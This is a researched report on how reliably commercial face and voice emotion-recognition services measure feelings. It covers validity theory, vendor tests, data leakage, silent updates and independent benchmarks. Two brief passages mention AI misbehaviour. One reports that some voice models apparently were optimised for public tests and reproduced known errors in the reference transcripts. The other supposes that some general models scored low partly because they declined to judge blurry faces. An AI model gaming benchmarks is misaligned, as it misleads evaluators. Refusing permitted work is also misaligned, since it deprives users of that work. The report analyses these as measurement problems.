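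The scores are much more informative about groups than about individuals. A single American viewer's face predicted the average feeling about a video with a correlation of 0.26, and a single Japanese viewer's face did so with a correlation of 0.14. Averaging the faces of many viewers and adjusting for the limited number of responses raised the correlations to 0.70 and 0.80.

Averaging works because individual differences partly cancel out. In the American data, one face captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average expression. With N for the number of viewers, the paper's formula simplifies to:

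share captured by N faces = 0.145 × N ÷ (0.145 × N + 0.855)

This gives 63% for ten viewers and 84% for thirty. A market researcher comparing advertisements can learn something useful from thirty faces, but averaging across people doesn't help a manager who wants to know about one employee. Averaging also can't correct for a feeling that everyone hides, so if thirty employees smile politely at bad news, the average will still reflect their smiles.

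The researchers got the 0.26 by comparing a face with the average feeling of viewers in the same country, so even that figure does not show how well a face reveals its owner's feelings. In a separate analysis, they compared people's faces with their own reports. Of the variation in feelings that faces could explain, 70% was specific to the individual, which suggests that faces carry some information about individual feelings. Cowen and colleagues could not estimate how reliably people reported their own feelings, so they leave open how accurately faces predict them.

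The conditions also favoured visible emotion. The researchers told participants to "use your face expressively" so that others could understand their feelings, an instruction added after some people in a pilot study said they had suppressed their reactions. An employee talking to her manager has more reason to suppress her reactions than someone watching videos alone. Sadness and anger also fell into a single category because facial expressions did not distinguish them well, which is a problem for anyone who wants an alert only for anger. Cowen and colleagues say their findings do not support the idea that facial movements are diagnostic of underlying emotional states.

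### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is named for. A construct is something, such as intelligence or anger, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of American healthcare programmes that chose patients by the expected cost of their care, assuming that the sickest patients would cost the most. Patients with poor access to care had lower costs than equally sick patients with good access, so the measure understated their needs. Using a smile to measure happiness has a similar flaw, because people who have to be polite at work will look happier than they are.

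A measure also needs to be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result at different times if what it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, which is a reason to distrust the score. But a reliable score can still be invalid. A service could give the employee 0.9 for joy every time it processed the recording and still be wrong about her feelings.

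Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Here is how they might apply to a score named "anger":

| Aspect | What a customer would check |
|---|---|
| Face validity | The scores look plausible to people who know the recordings. |
| Content validity | The vendor states which sense of anger it means, and the score covers all of it and nothing else. |
| Convergent validity | The scores agree with an established measure of the same kind of anger. |
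| Discriminant validity | The scores don't mainly track something else, such as a loud voice. |
| Predictive validity | The scores predict related facts that the model didn't use, such as complaints. |
| Hypothesis validity | The scores fit well-supported expectations, such as more anger after bad news. |
| Consequential validity | Using the scores has acceptable effects on people. |

To test scores for perceived anger, a customer can compare them with the judgements of a new group of raters. For felt anger, the obvious comparison is with people's own reports, although those have errors too. A service's score for the employee's clip could match the raters' judgements but not the employee's own report.

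Agreement between two services is weak evidence that their scores are right if both were trained on the same kind of label. Jacobs and Wallach describe this problem in tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Several such tools use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so their scores would probably agree even where arrests are misleading. Two emotion services trained on raters' judgements could likewise agree that the employee is happy when the employee is not.

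A score can also be useful without measuring feelings. Hume AI advised customers to test whether its scores improved predictions of outcomes they already cared about, such as customer satisfaction. Jacobs and Wallach treat predictive validity as mainly a matter of usefulness, so better predictions would not show that an "anger" score measures felt anger.

### Aims and data in speech research

Research on emotion in speech often has this problem. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 papers and compared the uses that researchers gave as their motivation with the recordings they worked on. The most common aim was to help voice assistants and other interactive systems respond more naturally. Other aims included supporting healthcare and education, and screening emergency or customer-service calls.

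In the research, 64% of the papers used at least one of the same six collections of recordings, four of which consist of acted speech. People other than the speakers often supply or check the labels, so Wong and colleagues say this work is more accurately described as identifying how third parties perceive a speaker's emotions. A model trained on such labels would probably label the employee's bright "No problem" as happy.

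The mismatch was clearest in healthcare, where the aim is usually to learn about a patient's mental health and the true feeling matters most. Of the 16 papers that gave healthcare as a motivation, 11 relied almost entirely on acted speech. Three used only recordings the researchers collected for the purpose, and two used a collection designed to capture stress.

The survey covers published research, not commercial services, and a different sample of papers might give other figures. Standard collections let researchers compare their models with earlier ones, but a collection's popularity does not show that it suits a particular use. The most popular, IEMOCAP, appeared in 41% of the papers, including at least one for every motivation in the survey. It contains scripted and improvised scenes, which Wong and colleagues consider closest to films and video games, yet only 2 of the 16 papers that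 relied on it exclusively gave entertainment as a motivation.

Wong and colleagues suggest either finding better data for these aims or choosing aims that suit the data. IEMOCAP includes the actors' own assessments of their emotions as well as the annotators' labels, so researchers could use it to study where the two differ. For voice assistants, researchers could record people who believe they are talking to a computer while a hidden person controls its replies, then ask them what they felt. Their answers would provide the label missing from the employee's recording.

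## How do vendors validate their services, and does a result survive an update?

Testing a service against raters' labels can show at most that its scores match perceived emotion. To judge even that, a buyer needs to know what material the vendor used, who labelled it, how the vendor measured success, whether results differed between languages and groups, and which version of the model produced them.

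Hume AI advertises specific results, though an older post on its blog gave no figures when it called its models "the most accurate and multidimensional to date". The company's *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI* is more specific, but the studies it cites tested people rather than its models. In one, listeners in the US and India agreed on at least 12 emotional meanings in the tune of speech when the words stayed the same. This doesn't show how well the service assigns its labels.

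Hume AI's current documentation describes every score as a probability, which implies that the scores are calibrated, but its overview page contains no calibration or accuracy figures.

### Hume's October 2026 evaluation

On October 6, 2026, Hume AI published *Behind Hume's Expression Measurement Models for Face and Voice*, a post on how it developed and evaluated the models in its new API. In the speech comparison described in the first section, Hume's model had the highest overall AUC among 11 systems on 32 public collections. Hume AI also says that, on a set of synthetic faces, its model agreed more closely with experts' intensity ratings than any other model it compared.

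A model is less likely to win by luck on 32 collections than on one. But with about 9,000 recordings in total, the collections average only about 280 each. If a collection of that size covers seven emotions, it has about 40 recordings of each, and an AUC of 0.80 for one emotion would have a margin of error of roughly 0.08 either way. The overall ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any comparison on the one collection that resembles a buyer's own calls.

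An overall AUC can also hide poor results on some collections. A model that scores 0.90 on 30 collections of actors and 0.60 on two collections of phone calls averages 0.88. A rival that scores 0.85 on all 32 would rank lower, but a call centre should prefer it. Hume's product page doesn't name the collections or give the AUC values, so a buyer can't use it to check for weak results on particular collections. Hume also supplies datasets for public research competitions, so a buyer should ask whether any of the 32 collections came from Hume.

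The product page doesn't name the set of synthetic faces either. One public set that fits the description is EmoNet-Face HQ, the 2,500 computer-generated faces that psychologists rated from 0 to 7. According to Intel, it contains 10,000 expert annotations, an average of four per face, and its makers asked the image generator for people of varied age, gender and ethnicity. That variety makes it easier to compare groups fairly. The makers also asked for clear, full-face expressions, so a good result on this set would be weak evidence that a service can read a tired employee looking sideways at a second screen.

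"Agreement" is also ambiguous. If it means correlation, a model's ratings could be half the experts' ratings for every face and still count as perfect agreement, just as halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged.

### Why a high AUC can go with low accuracy

AUC takes one label at a time, so for anger it compares clips only by their anger scores. Choosing a single label for a clip is a different task, because it requires comparing that clip's anger score with its scores for frustration and sadness. Here is an invented service that does the first task perfectly and the second no better than chance:

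| Clip | Reference label | Anger | Frustration | Sadness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anger | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | frustration |
| 2 | anger | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.05 | frustration |
| 3 | frustration | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | frustration |
| 4 | frustration | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 | frustration |
| 5 | sadness | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | frustration |
| 6 | sadness | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | frustration |

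In each score column, the two clips labelled with that emotion score highest, so the AUC is 1 for all three emotions. But every clip scores highest for frustration, so a dashboard that displays the top label is right for only two clips in six.

Separate cut-offs of 0.35 for anger, 0.75 for frustration and 0.30 for sadness would sort all six clips correctly. But finding these cut-offs requires labelled clips, and the same cut-offs may not suit other material.

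A service with a high AUC can also be poor at finding rare emotions. If an emotion occurs in 10 of 1,000 clips and the AUC is 0.95, a clip with the emotion ranks, on average, below about 50 of the 990 clips without it. A supervisor who listened to the 20 highest-scoring clips could miss most of the 10 clips with the emotion.

### When the test speakers are familiar

In *Beyond Accuracy* (October 2026), Baah-Mensah and Owusu examined a common flaw in research on emotion in speech. They trained and tested each of seven models from five published papers in two ways. First they split the recordings at random, as many researchers do, so the same speakers appeared in both the training and the test data. Then they tested the models only on speakers absent from training.

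One model, EmoFormer, had a published accuracy of 83% on EARS, a collection of recordings of 107 speakers expressing seven emotions. In the audit, it scored 80.43% with the random split and 49.55% on speakers who were not in the training data. Guessing would get 14.3%, so some of what the model learned applied to new speakers, but far less than the random-split score suggests. The new-speaker score is more relevant to a call centre, because most callers will not be in the training data.

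A model can learn how a particular actor performs anger, which helps it recognise anger in other clips from that actor. Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that much of the published accuracy comes from recognising speakers instead of emotions, but that isn't quite right. In the three smaller collections they used, each actor performs every emotion, so knowing who is speaking doesn't reveal the emotion.

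Test data also leaked into training in a second way. Developers often enlarge a collection by adding copies of clips with a different pitch or speed. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, a model can train on an altered copy of a test clip. The stricter test removed both these copies and the familiar speakers, so the fall in accuracy combines the two effects.

On EARS, the altered copies may matter more. The audit used 749 clips, exactly seven per speaker. If each speaker contributed one clip per emotion, the random split could not have divided two different angry clips from the same person between the training and test data, only a clip and its altered copy.

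Some of the other models had no altered copies to leak, which gives a better idea of the effect of familiar speakers:

| Model | Collection | Altered copies | Random split | New speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoFormer | EARS (107 speakers) | yes | 80.43% | 49.55% |
| EmoFormer | SAVEE (4 speakers) | yes | 89.07% | 29.58% |
| Recurrent network | EMO-DB (10 speakers) | no | 79.01% | 59.95% |
| Network using wav2vec2 | EMO-DB (10 speakers) | no | 96.79% | 89.91% |

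Across the three smaller collections, accuracy fell by 6.9 to 31.4 points in the nine tests without altered copies, and by 29.2 to 63.1 points in the twelve tests with them. The models also differ in other ways, so these ranges don't cleanly separate the effects of the two leaks. They do show that familiar speakers alone can inflate a result considerably.

The model that held up best used wav2vec2, a network already trained on 960 hours of unlabelled speech. Commercial services built on similar networks may therefore lose less than EmoFormer did. The audit included no commercial services, and Hume doesn't say on its product page whether any speakers in its 32 test collections also appear in its training data.

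### Other ways a test can flatter a model

Using fewer emotions makes a test easier. With new speakers, the recurrent network in the audit scored 81.32% on EMO-DB when choosing between anger, happiness, sadness and neutral, but 59.95% with all seven emotions. Part of the difference is due to chance, since random guessing gets 25% with four labels and 14.3% with seven. A buyer who sees "81% accurate" needs to know how many labels the model could choose from.

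Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of recordings. Krumhuber et al. (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, found that video length, face size, head rotation and movement all significantly affected recognition accuracy. They also describe a trade-off between how realistic a collection is and how uniform its expressions are. Two vendors with equally good models could report different accuracies just because one tested on larger faces.

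Many developers also leave out clips on which raters disagree. Intel mentions 4,692 "high-agreement" samples in its description of EmoNet-Voice, a speech collection related to the synthetic faces. Leaving out disputed clips gives cleaner reference labels, but real callers include people whose feelings are hard to read. Suppose a service correctly classifies 85% of 600 clear calls and 50% of 400 ambiguous ones. Its accuracy on all 1,000 calls is 71%, but it would score 85% on a test that drops the ambiguous calls.

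A public test set can lose its value if a model has been trained on it. In a July 2026 post on Hugging Face, Hume reported signs that some voice models were optimised for well-known public tests. Several reproduced known errors in the reference transcripts, and some filled in words that Hume had masked in the audio. Those tests measured transcription, but emotion collections have also been public for years and could leak into training data in the same way. Such leaks could skew Hume's own comparison on public collections in either direction, depending on which of the 11 systems had been trained on the recordings.

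### A hiring module with published calibration

Bombardelli, Serrani and colleagues (2026), who work for the contact-centre company Atento, tested software that assesses how job candidates speak. Their paper, *A Multilingual Voice Analytics Module for Contact-Center Hiring*, gives much more detail than a typical product page. The software covers emotion (a calm, professional voice), communication and rhythm. For each topic, an audio model gives a provisional verdict on whether there is a problem, and a language model reviews it using the transcript and measurements such as pitch and pauses.

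The researchers reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the ten-call example from the first section, the service's reports matched the reference labels for 70% of calls. The service labelled 50% of the calls angry, and 40% of all the calls were angry according to the reference labels, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Atento's combined system had a kappa of 0.536, lower than the 0.607 for the audio model alone.

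They also reported expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a system's confidence and how often it is right. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group and average the gaps, weighted by group size. In the ten-call example, the gap is 0.19 for the five highest anger scores and 0.01 for the five lowest, so the error is 0.10. Atento's combined system scored 0.053, compared with 0.091 for the audio model alone, so its confidence scores were more accurate, although the audio model agreed better with the raters.

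The test was small and favourable to the software. Sixteen Atento volunteers supplied 94 speech segments, which gave 282 items across the three topics. The researchers then excluded every item that raters had labelled "undetermined", leaving 123. A recruiter using the system would also get verdicts on items like the other 159, and Bombardelli and colleagues report that the system tended to find no problem in such cases. Split into ten confidence groups, the 123 items average about 12 per group, too few for a precise calibration figure.

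The raters saw the software's verdict and the evidence it cited, then marked whether they agreed, which could have drawn them towards its answer. Only one clip contained a clear communication failure, so the near-perfect agreement on that topic is almost no evidence of how well the system detects failures. The paper also gives two values for its main accuracy measure, 0.83 in the abstract and 0.861 in the results table.

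Most of these weaknesses are visible only because the researchers disclosed how they ran the test. Despite the word "multilingual" in the title, they tested only Brazilian Portuguese, and they left comparisons between groups of speakers for later. A company would need both tests in other languages and those comparisons to use the module on real applicants.

### What changes after an update

A cloud vendor can replace the model behind a service without any change to the customer's software. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) sent the same labelled material to commercial services in spring 2020 and spring 2021. They tested 36 service-dataset combinations, covering sentiment, facial emotion and speech recognition. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of them. Because the material was unchanged, they attribute these changes to vendor updates.

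Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, added a third round of tests in 2022 and published the individual answers. The yearly figures show that six of the 12 changes involved sentiment or facial emotion. Four were in Amazon's sentiment service, one was in Microsoft's face service and one was in Google's. Here are some of the accuracies:

| Service | Test material | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
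| Amazon sentiment | English film reviews (IMDB) | 79.1% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Amazon sentiment | Chinese texts (WAIMAI) | 82.4% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Google sentiment | English film reviews (IMDB) | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Microsoft faces | FER+ | 81.4% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Microsoft faces | RAFDB | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Google faces | EXPW | 66.3% | 65.2% | 65.2% |

Most of these changes are small, and many services didn't change at all. Baidu's sentiment service was stable but inaccurate, scoring 51.6% on the English film reviews in all three years, which is close to chance for a choice between positive and negative.

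Many of a service's answers can also change while its accuracy stays nearly the same. About 10% of Amazon's answers on the film reviews changed, but its accuracy moved by about one point. In a set of 25,000 reviews, that is about 2,500 changed answers. If each answer is either positive or negative, roughly 1,375 of these were newly wrong and 1,125 newly right. Microsoft's labels changed for about 3% of the faces in RAFDB, with almost no effect on accuracy. A company comparing this year's customers with last year's could mistake such changes for a change in mood.

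Confidence scores can change even when the answers stay the same. On the film reviews where Amazon's answer didn't change, its average confidence shifted by 7.8 points between rounds. Chen and colleagues report a rise for English in their main text but a fall in a figure caption. If an anger score fell from 0.80 to 0.73 after an update, the rule from the first section that sends messages above 0.75 to a human agent would no longer apply to that message.

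These studies end in 2022, and Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion scores for faces, so a buyer can't use their figures to judge how often today's services change. Hume AI says in *The Science of What a Voice Reveals* that its models "change every quarter". At that rate, the model it tested for the October 2026 post could be out of date by early 2027.

The version number may not show that a service has been updated. The only version mark in Hume AI's documentation is "/v1/" in the web address, and it did not change when the company shortened its list of speech labels. It identifies the format of requests and replies, not the model that was validated. A buyer would need a separate model version or date to know whether a published result still applied. To keep relying on that result, they would also need a contract that let them stay on the same model.

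### Finding out what changed

Providers rarely publish transparent evaluations of their updates, according to *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024). Their release notes are often too vague to help. Microsoft's note on a February 2022 update to its image service, for example, mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements".

The researchers studied six updates to image-tagging services and language models and found 63 kinds of material on which accuracy got significantly worse. Between 2020 and 2022, for example, the accuracy of Google's image service at tagging people in black-and-white pictures fell by 17.7 points, although the service improved overall. None of the updates concerned emotion scores, but an update could also make those scores less accurate for some groups, such as callers with a particular accent.

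A customer can detect this by keeping a fixed set of labelled examples, sending it to the service again after an update and comparing the new answers with the old ones one by one. A confusion matrix, which counts how often each true label gets each answer, shows where the changes are. In the 2021 study, IBM's speech recogniser lost seven points of accuracy on spoken digits, partly because the new model more often mistook "four" for "five". An emotion service might start to label frustrated callers as sad, and the overall accuracy wouldn't show which emotion was affected.

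Chen and colleagues also designed a method that needs fewer examples, by concentrating on those for which the service's answers vary most. It divides the examples into groups by true label and difficulty. The ideal number from each group is proportional to the group's share of the data multiplied by this measure of uncertainty:

uncertainty = √(1 − the sum of the squared shares of each answer)

Suppose there are three groups of equal size. The service always gives the same answer for the first, splits 90% to 10% between two answers for the second, and splits evenly between two for the third. The uncertainties are 0, 0.42 and 0.71, so with 1,000 requests, the ideal plan would use about 375 on the second group and 625 on the third. The method has to estimate these uncertainties as it goes, so it starts with two examples from each group. In tests on commercial services, it needed up to 90% fewer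 examples than random sampling for the same precision.

Many customers could rerun all their tests after an update. In 2022, Google charged $15 to analyse 10,000 faces, and Amazon charged $0.75 to score the sentiment of 10,000 texts. Labels for the test data cost more, but a customer can reuse them after every update. Customers also need to save their old scores, because Hume AI keeps a record of each request's settings but not of the measurements it returned.

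## How accurate are face services in independent tests?

On posed photographs taken in good light, the better face services match the reference labels about as often as people do. They do much worse on film stills and badly framed pictures, and sometimes they can't find the face. Most of the independent tests date from 2020 to 2022, so the results describe the versions then on sale. Microsoft's service, which many of the tests included, no longer offers emotion scores. In all these tests, accuracy means agreement with a label, which may differ from what the person felt.

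### Posed and spontaneous videos

Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, tested eight products on 937 short videos. In 467 of the videos, people posed the six basic emotions on instruction. The other 470 show students reacting to scenes from films and television, and the collection's makers labelled each reaction by their own judgement. Fourteen volunteers also labelled the videos.

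| Product | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 72.5% |
| Emotient (Facet) | 61.9% |
| VicarVision (FaceReader) | 57.3% |
| Neurodata Lab | 56.8% |
| Visage Technologies | 55.1% |
| Microsoft | 52.6% |
| Affectiva | 50.5% |
| MorphCast | 48.6% |
| CrowdEmotion | 48.4% |

Each product's score has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the test doesn't distinguish between products with similar scores. A program that always answered "happy" would have scored 29%. Facet, which scored highest, was already off the market because Apple had bought its maker, Emotient.

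The two best products came close to the volunteers on posed expressions, but most products were less accurate on spontaneous ones. Dupré and colleagues suggest this is because vendors train mainly on posed faces, which are more uniform. They also cite an earlier test in which CERT, a forerunner of Facet, recognised 89% of intense, stereotyped expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. People recognised 88% and 79% of the same expressions.

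The spontaneous videos are a poor test of anger detection because only three of the 470 are labelled as anger, compared with 196 for happiness. The results on these videos are therefore of almost no use to a company that wants alerts about angry customers.

The results also depend on how the researchers turned frame-by-frame scores into one answer per video. They converted each score p into odds and chose the emotion with the largest total:

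odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

A score of 0.5 becomes 1 and a score of 0.99 becomes 99, so one frame scored 0.99 counts as much as 99 frames scored 0.5. A customer who averaged the original scores instead could get a different result from the same product.

A second study from 2020, by Krumhuber et al., found no gap between people and software. It used two videos of each emotion from each of 14 collections, and both people and an automatic system averaged about 65% accuracy. The software's results varied more from one emotion and collection to the next. Both did better on posed expressions. The posed collection that Dupré and colleagues used had the third-highest recognition rate of the 14, and their spontaneous collection ranked twelfth, although most differences between collections were not statistically significant.

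### Studio photographs and film stills

*Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* (Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers, 2021) compared Microsoft's Azure Face, Megvii's Face++ and FaceReader, which customers install on their own computers. The test used 1,246 posed studio photographs and 1,387 stills from films such as the Harry Potter series. The film collection's creators found scenes by searching subtitles for emotional words, and trained coders then labelled the faces.

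| | Azure | Face++ | FaceReader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio photographs: accuracy | 81% | 79% | 97% |
| Film stills: no usable result | 20% | 0.5% | 74% |
| Film stills: accuracy where there was a result | 57% | 32% | 31% |
| Film stills: correct answers as a share of all stills | 45% | 32% | 8% |

The published accuracies leave out stills without a usable result. The last row counts them as misses, which affects FaceReader most because the researchers discarded any FaceReader result with a quality rating below 70%, following a recommendation for using the software. Even the results they kept were right less than a third of the time, so FaceReader was the least accurate product on film stills, although it had been the most accurate on studio images.

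Azure, Face++ and FaceReader all missed most of the angry faces. Azure failed to process a quarter of the 254 angry stills and recognised anger in 38% of the rest, so it found only about 72. Face++ found about 38 stills and FaceReader about 8. When Azure reported anger, it was right 87% of the time. Its reports of "neutral" were right only 38% of the time, so a dashboard showing mostly neutral faces could have missed a lot of emotion.

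The researchers also asked 101 people to label samples of both sets. People found the film stills harder too, and there was no significant difference overall between people and Azure on the stills. People were clearly better than all three products at recognising anger and fear.

The film stills show acted emotion, although people rated them as more genuine than the studio photographs (5.6 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). People in the stills are often talking, as they are on video calls, and Küntzler and colleagues suspect that the products sometimes misclassified a mouth open in speech as surprise.

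### Tilted, dark and blurred pictures

Phones and webcams add further problems. In *Benchmarking Commercial Emotion-Detection Systems using Realistic Distortions of Facial Image Datasets* (2021), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested five services on 838 posed photographs and on copies altered to imitate common faults in phone pictures. They counted an undetected face as an error.

The first row below gives each service's accuracy on the originals. The other rows give the percentage points it lost at the harshest setting. For tilt and for faces cut off at the side, they use the direction that lowered accuracy more.

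| | Amazon | Baidu | Face++ | Microsoft | Affectiva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 86.8% | 95.8% | 81.5% | 84.7% | 67.0% |
| Tilted by 45 degrees | 0 | 3 | 1 | 82 | 67 |
| Half the face cut off at the side | 15 | 38 | 50 | 85 | 67 |
| Lower half of the face cut off | 66 | 66 | 56 | 85 | 67 |
| 75% darker | 56 | 59 | 57 | 75 | 54 |
| 75% brighter | 42 | 92 | 59 | 84 | 60 |
| Heavy blur | 4 | 44 | 6 | 43 | 34 |
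| Heavy noise | 34 | 41 | 11 | 11 | 61 |

Holding a phone at an angle tilts the face in the image. At a 30-degree tilt, Microsoft's service lost only about five points, but at 45 degrees it found just one face in 20. Affectiva's product found no faces at 30 degrees.

Phone cameras often cut off part of the face because people rarely hold the phone squarely in front of them. Yang and colleagues cite a study that collected pictures from the front cameras of 11 phone users for two weeks and found that the whole face was visible only 29% of the time. The four most accurate services lost less than five points of accuracy when a quarter of the face was missing at the side, but between 20 and 34 points when the lowest quarter was missing, probably because they rely heavily on the mouth.

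A camera loses detail in the shadows when a room is dim and in the bright areas when a lamp is too strong. Moderate darkening, by 50%, lowered Amazon's accuracy by 19 points and Microsoft's by 4.

Camera shake, poor focus or a long exposure can cause blur, and a camera's electronics add random speckle, called noise. Light or medium blur made little difference to most services. But a camera in a dim room may use a longer exposure and amplify the signal, which adds blur and noise to an already dark picture. The researchers tested one fault at a time and used only posed faces, so a real evening call could give worse results than any single row suggests.

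At the harsher settings, Microsoft's service often returned nothing because it couldn't find a face. Amazon's found at least 94% of faces at every setting, but it labelled only 20% correctly when the lower half of the face was missing, not far above the 14% expected from guessing among seven labels. Customers can spot missing results more easily than wrong labels, which look like correct ones. Yang and colleagues recommend checking picture quality first, then discarding bad pictures or sending each to the service that best handles its particular fault.

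Kutt, Sobczyk and Nalepa's *Evaluation of Selected APIs for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions* compared Microsoft's service with one from Kairos on posed photographs, including some taken from 45 degrees to the side. Only Microsoft's could handle the side views. Kairos's service did better than Microsoft's only on anger, and it often failed to find a face or an emotion in two collections of mostly greyscale photographs.

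### Collections the model has not seen

Suresh, Yeo and Ong (2021), in *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*, tested how well models transfer between 12 picture collections, six from laboratories and six from sources such as web searches, films and YouTube. They first trained their own standard neural network on one collection at a time. It averaged 76.4% on separate pictures from the same collection and 42.0% on pictures from a different one. Training on the other 11 collections together raised the cross-collection average to 65.6%. Each tenfold increase in training data added only about 10 points.

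The researchers then tested three commercial services. Microsoft's announcement in June 2022 cut the test short, so Azure's results cover only seven collections. On average, Rekognition was 30 percentage points less accurate than the network trained on the same collection, Face++ 25 and Azure 17. Their average accuracies were therefore roughly 46%, 51% and 61%.

That comparison is unfair to the services, because a network trained on a collection also learns the habits of the people who labelled it. Comparing them with the network trained on the other 11 collections is fairer, and that network still did better, with 66% across all 12 collections and 67% on Azure's seven. A buyer in 2022 could therefore have paid for a service that was less accurate on these pictures than a common research network trained on public data.

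Some of the gap comes from mismatched emotion lists. The collections use the six basic emotions plus neutral, but Rekognition has no "neutral" label. When its top label was "calm" or "confused", the researchers used the highest-scoring of the six emotions instead, so Rekognition could never classify a neutral face correctly. Neutral faces make up about 17% of the average test set. If the researchers counted all of them as errors, this choice could account for more than half of Rekognition's 30-point gap.

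Yang and colleagues evidently treated "calm" as neutral, because they report that Amazon found 98% of neutral faces. Both choices are defensible, but they produce very different accuracy figures for the same service. A buyer who compares published accuracies needs to know how the testers translated the labels.

Face detection also varied with the type of picture. All three services found almost every face in the laboratory pictures. On FER-2013, a collection from web searches, Face++ missed 67.9% of faces, Azure 13.9% and Rekognition 0.8%. Suresh and colleagues could not explain the Face++ result, but the FER-2013 pictures are only 48 pixels wide, which may be too small for its detector. Face++ found every face in the film stills. The accuracy gap for Face++ ranged from 11 points on one collection to 79 on another, so an average over 12 collections is a poor guide to how a service will do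 on a customer's own pictures.

### When services agree with each other

Human labels are expensive, so one alternative is to check services against each other. Belyaev, Perepelkina and colleagues (2019), in *Overview of the Advancements in Automatic Emotion Recognition*, compared products from Affectiva, Microsoft, Amazon and Neurodata Lab on three collections. They assumed that consistent answers indicate reliability. The three most accurate products, from Microsoft, Neurodata Lab and Amazon, also agreed with each other more, which the researchers saw as a promising step towards replacing human labels with automatic ones.

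This was not an independent test. The publisher PeerJ lists Perepelkina as chief research scientist at Neurodata Lab, whose product was among those that came out well. The finding may still be right, since accurate services will often agree on the correct answers. But it is about which products are better overall, and two products agreeing on a particular answer doesn't mean that answer is right.

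How much agreement tells a customer depends on whether the services make the same mistakes. Suppose two services, each choosing among seven labels, correctly identify half of 100 frightened faces:

| How the services make mistakes | Faces they agree on | Share of those that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| On unrelated faces, spread evenly over the six wrong labels | 29 | 86% |
| On unrelated faces, always answering "surprise" | 50 | 50% |
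| On the same faces, always answering "surprise" | 100 | 50% |

In the last row, the services agree on every face and are wrong about half of them. Real services also tend to share errors. Yang and colleagues found that Amazon, Face++, Microsoft and Affectiva all tended to miss fear and report too much surprise. In the test by Küntzler and colleagues, all three products tended to label emotional film stills as neutral.

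Vendors that train on the same public collections of posed faces are likely to make the same mistakes, because their training data includes few mild or mixed expressions. Agreement between services is more useful when a customer has labelled some of its own pictures and has checked how often the services are right when they agree.

### General models and products now on sale

Recent research has focused more on general AI models than on specialist products. *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) reports results for two older models that were not specially trained on the test collections. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 76% on RAF-DB, a collection of pictures from the web, and 57% on film stills. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 71% and 52%. The stills come from the same collection that Küntzler and colleagues used, though perhaps not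 the same selection. On the stills, these general models already did about as well as Azure had in 2021.

*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much wider spread of scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models exceeded 60% overall, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored below 25%. Even the best models reached only about 50% on the harder collections, which include the film stills. The researchers attribute most of the OpenAI models' errors to failing to get enough information from blurry faces, which is surprising because GPT-4V scored much higher on RAF-DB. The low scores may also partly reflect caution, since a model that declines to judge a blurry face would score badly too. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which these tests don't cover.

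Specialist products have had less attention. *Feeling Machines* (2025) lists several that were on the market in 2025, including Affectiva, FaceReader, MorphCast, Visage, Viso Suite and Imentiv AI. There is no sign of an independent accuracy test from 2025 or 2026 for most of them, or for the face services from Amazon, Google and Hume, though one may exist. These are the latest results found for each:

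| Product | Latest independent test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | Suresh and colleagues, versions up to about 2022 | roughly 46% over 12 collections |
| Google Vision API | Chen and colleagues, 2022 | 65% on the EXPW collection |
| FaceReader | Küntzler and colleagues, 2021 | 97% on studio photographs, 31% on usable film stills |
| Affectiva | Yang and colleagues, 2021 | 67% on posed photographs |
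| Visage | Dupré and colleagues, 2020 | 55% on videos |
| MorphCast | Dupré and colleagues, 2020 | 49% on videos |
| Hume AI (faces), Viso Suite, Imentiv AI | none found | |

*Empathic Prompting* (2025) cites validation work in which FaceReader's accuracy for happiness typically exceeds 95%. Happiness is the easiest emotion for these products to recognise, and a high score for it doesn't imply similar accuracy on other emotions or harder pictures. In the 2021 test, FaceReader recognised every happy face in the studio photographs it processed, but only 42% of those in the film stills.

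The lack of recent independent accuracy figures matters most for Rekognition, because a developer can open an AWS account and start scoring customers' emotions from their faces the same day. *Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025) notes that any AWS account holder can use Rekognition's face analysis, whereas Microsoft restricts access to some features of Azure Face.

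## How accurate are voice services in independent tests?

In a 2026 comparison on acted recordings with no background noise, the best voice system chose the right emotion from seven options for 44% of clips. On real telephone conversations, research models and general AI models often miss anger, the emotion call centres usually want to detect. Independent tests of call-centre products are very rare, so most of the evidence comes from similar models.

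### Six systems on the same clips

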